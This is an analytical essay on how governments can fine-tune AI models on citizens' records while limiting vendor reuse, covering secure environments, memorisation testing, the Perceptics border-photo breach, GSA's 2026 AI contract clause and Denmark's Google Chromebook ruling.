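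Google's documents give conflicting time limits and storage locations. Google's help page gives a limit of 30 days for these newer models, while the contract text in Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed 60 days in May 2026. On the help page, Google also commits to storing data in the customer's chosen region, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says the logs for OpenAI's newer models are stored in the United States by default. The customer's encryption key does not protect the abuse-monitoring logs in either place. A buyer should assume that the longest period and the widest storage area apply until Google confirms otherwise in writing.

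### Inside a secure data environment

Work in a secure data environment, such as the NHS England one where researchers trained Foresight, goes through four steps.

Approval comes first, and it covers each person as well as the project. Access goes to named vendor employees rather than to the company, and each has their own login so the agency can trace what that person did.

The agency's own staff then replace names, addresses and identity numbers with codes and load only the fields the project needs. This is easier with hospital codes than with letters, where a name or street can appear in any sentence. Coded records can still identify a person, so they stay inside.

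Developers can also bring their code to the data. In NHS England's environment, researchers log in remotely and see the coded records on screen. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built another platform, OpenSAFELY, in 2020 to study Covid using GP records. Its users write their code against dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the code inside the data centres of the companies that already store the real records for GPs. Users never see an individual patient's record, and OpenSAFELY publishes their code and a log of each run.

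A contractor could in principle fine-tune a model in the same way, without any of its staff reading a letter. But when the model gets letters wrong, someone has to read them to find out why. The agency would need officials who can study the mistakes and describe them to the contractor without quoting the letters. That takes longer, and few contractors will like it, but it removes their best reason for asking to see the originals.

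Finally, a trained checker from outside the project examines every file that someone wants to take out. Most are tables and charts, and the checker looks for anything that singles out a person. A table showing one patient with a rare disease in a small town would not pass.

These steps stop a contractor from keeping an extract of the data, using the officials' labels to train another product, or taking the adapted model. They offer less protection against the company that supplies the computers. In the case of Foresight, the public has only NHS England's assurance that its suppliers could not see the data.

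### When the file that leaves is a model

Output checks work because a person can read a table and judge it. That isn't possible with an adapter, and releasing one may release some of the letters it memorised during training.

Checkers therefore have to test the model's behaviour. One method is to plant a false record in the training data, such as an invented letter with a random nine-digit reference number. After training, they calculate the probability the model gives that number as the next part of the letter, and rank it against all the other possible numbers or a large sample of them. If the model learned nothing about the number, its rank will be random. If the number ranks first out of a billion, the model has almost certainly memorised it, and has probably memorised real details too.

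Another test compares the model's errors on letters from the training file with its errors on similar letters left out of the file. If the gap is large, an outsider who already has a copy of someone's letter could work out whether it was in the file. When the file contains benefit claims or psychiatric referrals, a person's inclusion in it is itself private information.

Passing both tests is weak evidence of safety, because testers find only what they look for. Anyone who holds the weights can keep trying to extract the data for years with better methods, but an agency that keeps the model in-house can limit and log the questions people ask it. Developers can lower the risk by training with differential privacy, which limits how much each letter can affect the weights and adds random noise, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

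Leaving the model in the environment and sending new letters to it there is safer, as NHS England was able to leave Foresight in place during the pause. The agency then has to run a daily service in a place designed for research, with enough computers and on-call support staff. If it releases the model, it should protect the model file as strictly as the letters.

### How Perceptics took the travellers' faces

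Keeping records on government premises does not by itself stop them from leaving. In 2018 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing whether cameras at a border crossing in Anzalduas, Texas, could photograph people in moving cars well enough for face recognition. Unisys was the main contractor, and its subcontractor Perceptics installed and maintained the cameras. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, later investigated a cybersecurity incident during the pilot. The resulting report, *Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), is the fullest account.

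Perceptics employees visited the site under approved work orders at least three times between August 2018 and January 2019, for jobs such as replacing lenses. They copied images from the computer that held them to an unencrypted USB hard drive, took the drive to the company's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and uploaded the images to its server. No work order allowed this, and CBP did not know. Unisys concluded that Perceptics wanted the images "to improve performance". It is unclear whether that meant the performance of the cameras in the pilot or of the company's products in general, but the inspector general described the copying as for the staff's own use.

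In May 2019 Perceptics found that hackers had broken into its network. When the company did not pay the 20 bitcoin they demanded, the hackers posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. Perceptics had held about 184,000 image files from the pilot, or about 100,000 without duplicates, and CBP found 19 of them among the posted files. The hacked network also held more than 105,000 licence plate images. CBP had let Perceptics use these to improve its plate readers, but the company had kept them beyond the one-year limit.

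The paperwork was in order. The data protection clauses had passed correctly from CBP to Unisys and from Unisys to Perceptics, whose staff had completed their privacy training and signed rules of behaviour. CBP and its privacy office had produced 56 privacy documents for the wider programme. But the site did not have a blocked USB port or encrypted images. Unisys then failed to report the incident within an hour, as it was required to do, and CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys.

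CBP disputed the finding that it had not protected the data adequately. Its chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, blamed "a subcontractor who disregarded the terms of their contract", as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). The subcontractor did break the rules, but agencies choose controls to guard against vendors that do. CBP disabled the ports soon after the breach, which suggests it could have done so earlier. The inspector general also held that CBP was responsible for securing the equipment even though Perceptics had supplied it.

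### India's identity authority and Sarvam AI

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) chose isolated hosting for a system that talks to residents by voice. UIDAI runs Aadhaar, the identity number that more than a billion people use. Its agreement with Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, took effect on 18 March 2025, and the government published the main terms in Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI* (2025):

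- Sarvam's system runs on UIDAI's own premises, inside an "air-gapped" network, meaning one with no outside connection.
- No data leaves UIDAI's secure environment at any stage.
- The agreement lasts one year, and the parties may extend it by one more.
- UIDAI owns the solution.
- Sarvam's staff built it alongside UIDAI's technology centre as volunteers, under a policy that lets companies contribute.

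The system asks people about their enrolment, including whether anyone overcharged them, and warns them of suspicious attempts to use their identity. It launched in ten languages. Sarvam AI later reported, in the undated *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians*, that the system had served 40 million residents and that every component, including the model, runs inside UIDAI's network. The government repeated in a February 2026 document that the system would operate on UIDAI's premises (Press Information Bureau).

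These terms would prevent most reuse. Recordings of millions of Indians speaking ten languages would be valuable to a company that sells speech technology, but Sarvam cannot train other products on recordings that never leave. However, the evidence comes from the two parties, and it is unclear whether anyone independent has checked the isolation. The isolation also cannot be complete, because a system that phones residents must connect to the telephone network somewhere. An auditor would want to start with that connection.

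The published terms do not state whether Sarvam fine-tuned its model on residents' records, so this example is better evidence about hosting than about training. They also do not specify what the volunteers could see while they built the system or what they could take back to their employer. The first year ended in March 2026, and it is unclear whether UIDAI used its option for a second year.

Isolation costs an agency more than the other arrangements. The agency needs its own AI chips and engineers, and it has to bring in every software update by hand. It can use only an openly published model or one whose maker agrees to install it, as Sarvam did. When something breaks, the vendor's technician may have to come in person, which is how Perceptics got its access.

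### Matching the records to an arrangement

An agency can choose where to run the training by asking what would happen to the people whose data is in the file if a vendor kept a copy and then lost it.

- If the file describes no real person, as with published guidance or invented letters that officials have checked, the vendor's own service is good enough.
- If it holds routine personal details, such as changes of address with the names removed, the agency should use a cloud account that it controls, with its own key, a fixed region and retention set to zero.
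- If it discloses illness, debt, violence or immigration status, or joins up files from several departments, the agency should train in a secure data environment and keep the model there.
- If it holds something that people cannot change after a theft, such as faces or fingerprints, or that could get someone killed, such as a protected witness's address, the agency should use isolated hardware with blocked ports, and an official should accompany every vendor visit.

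A government should choose where to run the training based on the most sensitive record in the file, however rare such records are. Most letters to a benefits agency are routine, but a few describe abuse or suicidal thoughts, and nobody can be sure of finding them all before training starts.

A secure environment where nobody checks what leaves protects people less than a cloud account locked down by a competent team. An agency that cannot staff the arrangement its records require should change the data it trains on before it relaxes the arrangement. DWP did this when it trained its letter tools on synthetic letters, which moved the training file from the third group towards the first. An agency can also have the model look up records instead of training on them, which leaves none of them in the weights.

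Under the rule, training on the benefits agency's original letters would take place in a secure data environment. The daily sorting would have to happen there too, because the adapted model stays in that environment.

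## Writing the limits on reuse into the contract

Wherever a benefits agency trains its model, an outside firm will probably be able to read some of the data, so the contract has to specify what that firm may do with it. The most detailed public wording is clause 552.239-7001 from GSA, the US purchasing agency. The clause went through two drafts in 2026 before taking effect on 19 October. Vendors, lawyers and privacy groups publicly criticised both drafts and GSA changed the wording in response, so buyers elsewhere can see what vendors resisted and what the government kept.

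### Three versions in seven months

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a purchasing memo, M-25-22, that told agencies to include a permanent ban in their AI contracts. Unless the agency explicitly agrees, vendors may not use non-public data that officials enter, or the results, to train AI that they sell or release to others. GSA wrote its clause under that memo, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), but the clause covers much more than training.

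The first draft appeared on 6 March 2026 and applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned contractors that the draft would override every other contract term on AI, including a seller's own terms of sale. GSA meant to add the clause quickly to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. When companies asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the planned update. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, called this draft "governance by sledgehammer" because it tried to control the vendor's product as well as protect the government's data.

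GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June, limited to government data that large language models process. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including exempting trade secrets from the documentation duties and expressly protecting material that contractors already owned. The draft drew more than 75 comments over the summer. GSA released the final wording at the end of September, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

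GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may use new wording immediately and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date. They can add it to an existing contract at their discretion, "with appropriate consideration", meaning the government gives the contractor something in return. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations.

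An agency that signed with its vendor in 2025 may therefore have to negotiate for protections that a new customer gets automatically. The deviation also binds only GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys outside GSA's contracts gets the clause only if it chooses to copy it.

Anyone copying the clause should check the date of the text, because GSA keeps adding to the memo that contains it, RGO-2026-01, which was first signed in January 2026. Copies from before late September do not include the final AI clause, and GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

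### Which contracts it covers

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent, or a document or office tool in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The June draft had exempted language-model functions that were "incidental" to the purchase but did not define the word. Tillipman objected that an undefined term could decide whether a contract had any protection at all. Deciding whether a language model is a "material feature" also takes judgement, but an official can at least do so by looking at the product.

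The clause does not cover all work on citizens' records. Face recognition of the kind South Korea tried to build from travellers' photographs does not use a language model, so a US agency buying it would need other terms. The clause also does not apply when a contractor uses language models only on its internal systems. If an agency hires a firm to redact its archive of letters, and the firm uses its own in-house model and returns the redacted text, the clause may not apply, on Wiley's description, even though the firm has handled every letter in full. Will reports that a contracting officer can bring such a tool within the clause by identifying it, and an agency should do so before sending out original letters.

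### What counts as government data

Older federal contracts mostly governed who could copy a document and what happened to the copies. GSA's clause covers whatever officials put into the system and whatever comes out of it. According to Tillipman, "data outputs" in the June draft included logs, metadata, derivative data and synthetic data as well as the model's answers. Including synthetic data matters to an agency that follows the British example of training on invented letters, because a contractor that generates 10,000 synthetic letters from a redacted archive could not reuse them for its next customer.

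The final version excludes the vendor's "background data" from the definition of government data. Background data means content, reference works, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that the vendor had before the contract or developed independently of it. If an assistant quotes the vendor's legal handbook in a reply to a claimant, the reply is government data but the handbook still belongs to the vendor. Data that belongs to third parties is also excluded. Separate terms in the clause cover who owns software and models built for the government.

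The definition also excludes technical, system-level information. Tillipman accepts that such an exclusion is essential, because a vendor needs ordinary operating records to keep a service running, but she disagreed with GSA about where it should end.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

The June draft let a contractor use government data only to perform or support the contract, or for other purposes the contracting officer authorised in writing. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists training, fine-tuning and improving models among the forbidden uses. The draft also forbade certain business uses, such as studying an agency's demand to plan sales. Will's report on the final clause mentions no change to these rules except clearer access for firms that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance. These firms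 may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

The ban prevents a contractor from using the letters to improve a model that it sells to others. It still allows the contractor to fine-tune a model on them for the agency, since that is the work the agency is paying for.

This distinction would have helped in the Perceptics case, where it was unclear what the company wanted the travellers' photographs to improve. Using them to improve the cameras at that crossing would arguably have been support, but GSA's wording would forbid using them to improve the company's products in general. A contractor that wants to copy records should have to state in writing whether the copies are for support or for general product improvement, and an official should approve the request before copying starts.

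Written authorisation is the weakest part of the scheme. Perceptics had permission to reuse licence plate images and still kept them too long. An authorisation therefore needs an end date and a named official who checks that the vendor has deleted the data. Claimants are not parties to the contract and have no say in the reuse of their letters, and a contracting officer may see a reuse request as a commercial matter. An agency should treat such a request as a new purpose and repeat the legal and risk checks it made before the first transfer.

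The clause also requires the contractor to control access to government data and keep it separate from other customers' data. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, the March draft called for logical segregation, in which customers may share machines but software permissions keep their data separate. Tillipman points out that the June draft did not require separate vendor staff for government and commercial work. The same engineer could repair the agency's system and then work on the commercial version.

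### What "we don't train on your data" leaves open

A vendor's promise not to train on an agency's data does not cover the records of how officials use the system, which Tillipman calls "data dust". M-25-22 has the same gap, because its ban covers only training on inputs and results.

The June draft tried to cover usage records, but its rule was circular. Technical data fell outside "data outputs" only if it contained no "government information" and no "government usage context", and GSA defined neither term. The draft listed performance metrics, token counts and processing times among the data that might be excluded. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text and vendors usually bill.) But the same token count could be excluded or not depending on what it revealed, and the draft gave no test for deciding.

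The contractor would have been the first to apply this rule, inside its own systems, perhaps thousands of times a day. The government could ask for existing documents, but the contractor had no duty to record how it had classified data or which rule it had used. By the time an official asked, the contractor might already have used the data. Any record wrongly classified as technical would also have lost most of the clause's data protections at once.

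Tillipman proposed three questions to replace the examples:

1. Did the government's own use of the system, under the contract in question, create the information as it now stands?
2. Does it show how the government works, beyond how well the system ran?
3. If no single record shows that, would the records taken together support a material inference about the government's non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

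Tillipman proposed this test to GSA at a listening session in July, and GSA adopted most of it. In the final clause, "government usage context" means a record or combination of records that exists because the government used the model under the contract. It must also reveal how the government works, or reasonably support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Tillipman was "obviously thrilled", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

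She had also asked GSA to decide whether to apply the test to one agency or to the government as a whole, and how strong an inference must be to count as material. Because the definition refers to "the Government", a vendor could argue that a pattern in one office reveals nothing material about the government as a whole. That argument looks weak, because how one office works is part of how the government works, but a buyer can remove the doubt by naming the ordering agency in the definition.

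The vendor still classifies the data first. Wiley reports that contractors show compliance through their subcontracts, written statements from subcontractors and records of their checks on those subcontractors. An agency can get more useful evidence by asking the vendor, before the system goes live, to list every stream of data the system will generate and to give its classification of each and the reason. GSA does much the same on its own AI platform, USAi, where it sorts system data into types and sets rules in advance for keeping and using each type.

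### Six items from one contract

Suppose a US benefits agency buys an assistant that looks up claimants' case files and drafts replies to their letters, and two thousand officials use it. The vendor's systems soon hold all six items below. The final definitions classify them roughly as follows.

| Item | Example | Government data? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An official pastes in a claimant's letter and asks for a reply | Yes, as an input |
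| Output | The draft reply | Yes, except any passage from the vendor's or a third party's own material |
| Token count | The system handled 40 million tokens on Tuesday | Usually not, as technical information |
| Spike in activity | One office's use quadruples in a week | Yes, as usage context |
| Vector index | Numbers that represent each passage in the case files | Almost certainly, as derivative data |
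| Design lesson | Officials prefer to see a draft before they answer questions | Unsettled |

The same records can show both total token use and a spike in one office's use. A daily total helps the vendor decide how many servers to run and reveals little about the agency. But suppose the vendor stores the count for each office, and the disability review office's use rises from its normal two million tokens a day to eight million in the first week of March. The log contains no claimants' names and no text. It exists because the government used the system, so the answer to Tillipman's first question is yes. It also suggests that the agency has begun a large review of disability claims, perhaps one that it has not announced. That inference about non-public workload is material to claimants, journalists or a company that sells review staff.

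A usage count is revealing because it is labeled with the office's name. If the vendor adds the counts together before storing them, it can still plan its capacity, and there is much less to argue about. If it needs separate counts to bill each office, it can keep them for that purpose and treat them as government data.

Look-up relies on a vector index. Software turns each passage of a case file into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, and finds relevant passages by comparing the lists. Each list is derived from a citizen's record, and researchers have rebuilt short passages almost word for word from such numbers. Because the index looks like technical data, though, a vendor might classify it that way. The June draft listed derivative data among the protected outputs, and neither Will's nor Wiley's account of the final definitions mentions its removal.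 The contract should still name the index, because its backups are easy to forget when someone deletes the files.

### When a lesson stops being government data

The design lesson is a harder case. Suppose the contract requires the vendor to find and fix the points where officials abandon drafts, and the logs show that officials give up when the assistant asks five questions before displaying any text. The logs are government data, and the vendor's written report on them may well be too. The contract covers changing the agency's version to display a draft first, but using the logs or the report to improve the commercial product would be a breach.

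But the vendor's engineers now know that people like to see a draft first, and they may have learned the same from a bank and an insurer. Tillipman asks whether a vendor that builds this principle into its commercial product is still using government data. The June draft did not settle that question. Neither does the contracting officer's power to authorise other uses, because it applies only after somebody has decided that a use falls outside the contract.

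Her suggestion borrows from the federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest. One rule covers a firm that learns useful non-public information on one contract and could exploit it when bidding for another. Officials look for hard facts showing that the firm had access to such information, then ask whether its safeguards dealt with the advantage. With AI, the government would also start by establishing who had access. If the same people or systems handled the agency's data and worked on the vendor's general product, the government could infer a prohibited use. The vendor could answer with evidence that it developed the idea independently, such as a dated product plan, separate teams, or a "clean room" in which developers work without access to the agency's information.

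The conflict rules cover only advantages in later federal competitions, but most of what a vendor learns about drafting tools is worth more in the commercial market. GSA could therefore borrow only the method and would have to write a new rule for AI. Tillipman wants the new rule to specify when applying a general lesson still counts as using government data, which safeguards are enough, when the vendor needs written permission and what proves independent development. Will's reports on the final clause mention no such rule, and Tillipman told her that "there's still a lot of work to do in this area".

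For citizens' records, I would let vendors keep lessons of this kind. Nobody can police what an engineer remembers, a ban would discourage good vendors, and other agencies would lose the benefit. But the permission should cover only lessons that people remember or write down without describing the agency. A vendor might also use the word "lesson" for adjusting a commercial model's weights using the agency's drafts. The contract should expressly exclude this because it is training, and the weights may retain pieces of the letters.

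### Notice and subcontractors

Under the final clause, a contractor must notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours. It must also report certain material changes within seven calendar days, such as those that weaken the model's safeguards or make its answers less truthful. The 72-hour duty is valuable because it covers misuse as well as theft, so a vendor that finds its own product team has been using an agency's logs has to report it.

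The deadline works only if the vendor admits that something happened and that it was material. The main contractor in the Perceptics case missed a much shorter deadline. A buyer could leave less to the vendor's judgement by listing events that always count, such as using the agency's data to train another model, copying it outside the agreed systems, or access by someone without approval.

The June draft set separate terms for each of four kinds of firm in the supply chain, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Letson and colleagues note that some of these firms might have no contract with the government. The final clause instead requires the main contractor to pass the terms down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data,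 and it counts only firms that handle the data as subcontractors.

Under this rule, whether a model's developer is covered depends on who runs the model. OpenAI appears to have no duties under the clause when Microsoft runs its model, but the terms should reach Anthropic when it runs Claude itself for Microsoft's customers. An agency that switches models therefore has to check that the right subcontract exists before the new model processes its first letter.

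It is less clear whether transcription firms are covered. A company that types up handwritten letters handles citizens' data, but a lawyer could argue that typing is not designing or developing AI. The agency should list transcription and labelling as covered work in the contract.

The main contractor remains responsible for all of this. It must use "best efforts" to check its subcontractors when it selects and oversees them, whereas the June draft required due diligence. This duty produces paperwork, but complete paperwork did not prevent the copying in the Perceptics case. The duty gives the agency a party to hold responsible afterwards, while blocked ports and encrypted files make copying harder.

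### Terms that officials click on

Officials often accept a vendor's terms without legal review. A "click-wrap" agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I agree", for example on opening a new feature, and a "browse-wrap" agreement claims to bind anyone who uses a website. Either could give the vendor a right to use customers' data to improve its products. The final clause takes precedence over both, and over any conflicting company policy or terms of service. The vendor therefore gains no new rights to claimants' letters when an official clicks a button or when the vendor changes the terms on its website.

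Precedence determines which terms prevail in a dispute but does not change how the software behaves. A service that keeps every prompt for 30 days by default will keep doing so until somebody changes the setting, whatever the contract requires. Where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model, the clause requires the contractor to provide the guidance, documents and technical capability needed to configure it. The agency should ask for that guidance before launch and have its own staff confirm each setting.

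### What the vendors objected to

Palantir, the data analysis company, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA responded to the second complaint, which had little to do with data, by cutting most of the language on those principles.

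Complaints about open models led to changes in the duties on data. The June draft assigned duties by role, so it could have given obligations to a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, even though that company never sees what users type. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, called the duties on such developers unworkable (PSC, 2026), and *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to exclude those that do not host a service. The final clause largely does what Nvidia wanted. GSA was right to agree, because a firm that never receives citizens' data cannot reuse it.

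GSA conceded less on its rules about foreign control of models. It relaxed them for open-source components and for models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data, but kept them for models whose developers publish only the weights. Few leading models are released with all three.

Other objections concerned the limits on reuse themselves. Speakers at the July session, summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird, wanted GSA to exclude all logs and metadata from the protected outputs. That would have let vendors use the spike in the disability office's activity. GSA excluded technical information but kept usage context protected, which is a sensible compromise as long as someone checks how the vendor sorts the two.

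Speakers also argued that the clause overrides standard commercial licences and may conflict with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which favours buying commercial products. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised a similar objection to the departure from commercial practice in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). GSA kept the override. Vendors have a fair point about the price, because a government-only limit on usage data may require separate systems and new promises from their own suppliers. The government will presumably pay for some of that or get fewer bids. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks some terms could deter technology companies from selling to the government.

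Privacy advocates responded more favorably. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the result "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data". That is a fair description, but GSA wrote the clause to protect the government's information, so it treats a claimant's diagnosis and an agency's workload in much the same way. An agency that holds sensitive records has to add its own terms to protect the people in them.

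### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

Public buyers in the European Union can add voluntary model clauses on AI to their contracts. A group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission published an updated edition in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The default rule on reuse resembles GSA's. The supplier may use the public body's data sets only to perform the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex.

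The European text focuses on the data sets used to develop a system. It treats a cleaned, labelled or enriched version of the public body's data as the public body's own, which suits fine-tuning well. When officials mark 50,000 letters as urgent or routine, those labels get the same protection as the letters. GSA's term "derivative data" may cover the labels too, but a buyer would have to argue the point. GSA's wording protects usage data better. A log of when officials work is not obviously a data set used in development, so a European buyer who wants to protect it should add a definition like GSA's.

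Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology purchases, also offers optional clauses. They cover suppliers that use AI while delivering a service as well as purchases of AI systems. GSA's clause can miss suppliers of the first kind, such as the firm that redacts an archive with its in-house model, so an American official could borrow from the Australian wording there. Both agencies revise their clauses from time to time, so buyers should use the current edition.

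## Getting vendors to give up product-improvement rights in their standard terms

GSA could put its own clause into federal contracts because it buys for much of the US government. A town council or a school usually signs the vendor's standard terms instead, and these may let the vendor use customer data to improve its products. Public buyers in Denmark, the Netherlands and the EU institutions have pushed Google and Microsoft to give up or narrow such rights. Getting changes took years, and the Danish and Dutch buyers later found gaps in them.

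Most of these disputes were about school and office software, and none were about fine-tuning. They still matter for adapted models because the same companies sell AI models, and much of the disputed data was usage data, which a vendor also collects when officials use an adapted model.

### When a processor uses the data for itself

A processor that sets its own purposes for using data becomes a controller for that use, and European regulators can penalise it for exceeding its instructions (EDPB, 2022). France's regulator, the CNIL, started from the same principle in its January 2022 guidance for vendors that want to reuse customers' data (datenrecht.ch, *CNIL*).

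A controller also needs its own legal basis. Suppose a contractor that sorts letters for a benefits agency wants to keep the logs and use them to improve the version it sells to insurers. The contractor needs a legal basis for this, and so does the agency, because giving personal data to another controller is itself a use of the data. A law that requires an agency to pay benefits will rarely mention product development by a vendor.

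Vendors can get around limits on reusing citizen data in two ways. European law allows reuse for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one, so a vendor can argue that improving a tool is compatible with providing it. A vendor can also write its standard terms so that it is the controller of some data from the start, as Google did in its terms for Danish schools. The vendor then breaks no instruction by using that data, and the public body has to show that it had a right to share the data.

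### Google in Danish schools

In 2019 a father in the Danish municipality of Helsingør complained that his child had been given a YouTube account at school. The municipality reported the matter to the Danish data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, in 2020. In September 2021 the regulator criticised the municipality and ordered a risk assessment. On 14 July 2022 it banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Google's Chromebook laptops and its Workspace for Education software. The municipality had until 3 August to stop the processing and delete data it had already transferred (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024, *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace*).

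The regulator suspended the ban in September after talks with Helsingør. By late October it had given the same four orders to Helsingør and 52 other municipalities, more than half of those in the country:

- change the contract so that it shows where Google acts as a controller, and for which purposes;
- map every flow of data through the whole set of products, and identify what goes to Google;
- redo the impact assessment;
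- submit a dated plan for fixing whatever remained unlawful.

The municipalities' association, KL, took over the work. It sent documents in November 2022 and again in January 2023, decided both times that they needed more detail, and delivered the full answer, with 32 annexes, on 30 June 2023. According to the regulator's decision of 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet (2024), KL had found that Google was a processor for the documents that pupils wrote and stored in Workspace. Google was a controller for "service data", mostly diagnostic information about how pupils used the products, and the controller for everything that passed through the ChromeOS operating system and the Chrome browser.

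The municipalities had no contract with Google that covered the operating system or the browser. Google's general terms of service applied instead, which are an agreement between Google and each user, in this case schoolchildren and their parents. Negotiating a municipality's own contract would therefore not have changed the terms that governed this data.

KL's work improved the contracts. In draft addenda, Google said it would not use the content of pupils' documents for marketing or to improve its products. It also limited its use of Workspace service data to improving Workspace and a few related cloud services that a municipality had bought. But Google still used data for its own purposes, and the regulator had to decide which of those purposes the law on Danish public schools allowed.

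| Google's purpose | Did the school law cover it? |
|---|---|
| Delivering the services, communicating with the municipalities and meeting legal duties | Yes |
| Improving the security and reliability of the services | Yes |
| Maintaining and improving Workspace for Education, ChromeOS and Chrome | No |
| Measuring the performance of ChromeOS and Chrome | No |
| Developing new features and services in ChromeOS and Chrome | No |

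KL had argued for a two-step legal test. The municipalities would first check that they could share data so that Google could deliver the service, and would then ask whether Google's further uses were lawful as Google's own reuse. The regulator rejected this because a public body must judge a handover by every purpose it knows about at the time, and Google had already written its further uses into its terms. The case therefore differed from one in which a company thinks of a new use only after receiving the data.

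KL also argued that schools can't prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools, and that vendors need technical data to keep the tools up to date. The regulator agreed that teaching tools have to develop, but objected that Google offers ChromeOS and Chrome to everyone, so data from pupils, who had no choice about using the products, would strengthen Google's position in the general market.

Google argued that its engineers work with large pools of pseudonymised data, for example to study how many school devices in a country use a feature or fail, and have no interest in any one pupil. The Danish regulator accepted that this made the processing less intrusive, so a less explicit law would be enough, but it found nothing in the school law that covered this use. Vendors make the same argument about usage data from AI systems.

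This reasoning partly fits a benefits agency, because claimants have to write to the agency just as pupils have to attend lessons. But in schools the pupils were the users, so usage data described them. In a benefits agency the users are officials, and claimants appear mainly in the text that officials process. European law would protect the officials' data and the claimants' text, but not a log that identifies nobody. GSA's clause protects such a log if it reveals how the government works.

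The regulator's distinction is also hard to apply, because a fix that stops a browser from crashing could count as improving "reliability", which was lawful, or as "maintenance and improvement", which was not. A buyer who copies the distinction should list the permitted tasks, such as fixing faults and blocking attacks, and forbid all others.

### How Google came to agree

Datatilsynet directed its order at the municipalities, not at Google. They had until 1 March 2024 to say how they would comply and until 1 August to do it. Anyone who ignored the order risked a fine or up to six months in prison. The regulator suggested three solutions. The municipalities could stop sending the data, which would probably require Google to build a way to block the transfers. Google could stop using the data for the forbidden purposes. Parliament could pass a sufficiently clear law to allow the sharing.

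In a letter published on 1 March, *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* (2024), industry representatives and suppliers to the Danish public sector warned that the decision would have far-reaching and unintended effects on the quality of public IT. KL asked the government for a legal basis, and three ministers promised in May to reply by 1 July. In June, KL announced that Google had agreed to stop using the data in question, according to DK Nyt's *KL*. The deal came less than five months after the order and left no immediate need for a law. The Danish government has since said that the regulator's three solutions can also guide other public bodies whose vendors use data for their own purposes.

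The regulator accepted the deal on 10 July 2024. DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024) described it as a promise by Google to stop collecting and using pupils' data. Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024), the justice minister's answer to parliament, draws on information from the regulator and describes a narrower promise, that Google would not use the data it collects for its own derived purposes. On this account, Google still receives some data, and the municipalities rely on it not to use that data for those purposes. In June, Allan Frank, an IT security specialist and lawyer at the regulator, had said the municipalities would need sensible ways to check that Google kept to the contract.

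The regulator's letter to KL set conditions that any public buyer could adopt. Unclear or secret terms must not prevent the buyer from assessing its processor. If changes to the service or the terms leave the buyer unable to show compliance, it must be able to suspend or stop the processing within the contract's notice periods. A buyer that cannot explain to the people concerned who handles their data, how, and in what role will not normally be able to show that it meets its legal duties.

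The case continued after the deal. On 29 January 2026 the regulator issued serious criticism of 51 municipalities, according to *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark* (Goldschmieding, 2026). This time it mainly faulted how they had checked and documented the work of Google's sub-processors outside the EU. The regulator had asked the EDPB for guidance on this part of the case, and the resulting opinion (EDPB, 2025) covers the duties of public bodies and companies whose processors hire further processors.

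The regulator also warned that municipalities that had not configured the products as KL specified would probably be breaking the law, because those settings prevent their use of Google's services from involving processing that has no legal basis. The negotiated promise therefore still depended on administrators in each municipality applying the right settings. The regulator added that the municipalities could have avoided the affair by making their assessments before they bought the product.

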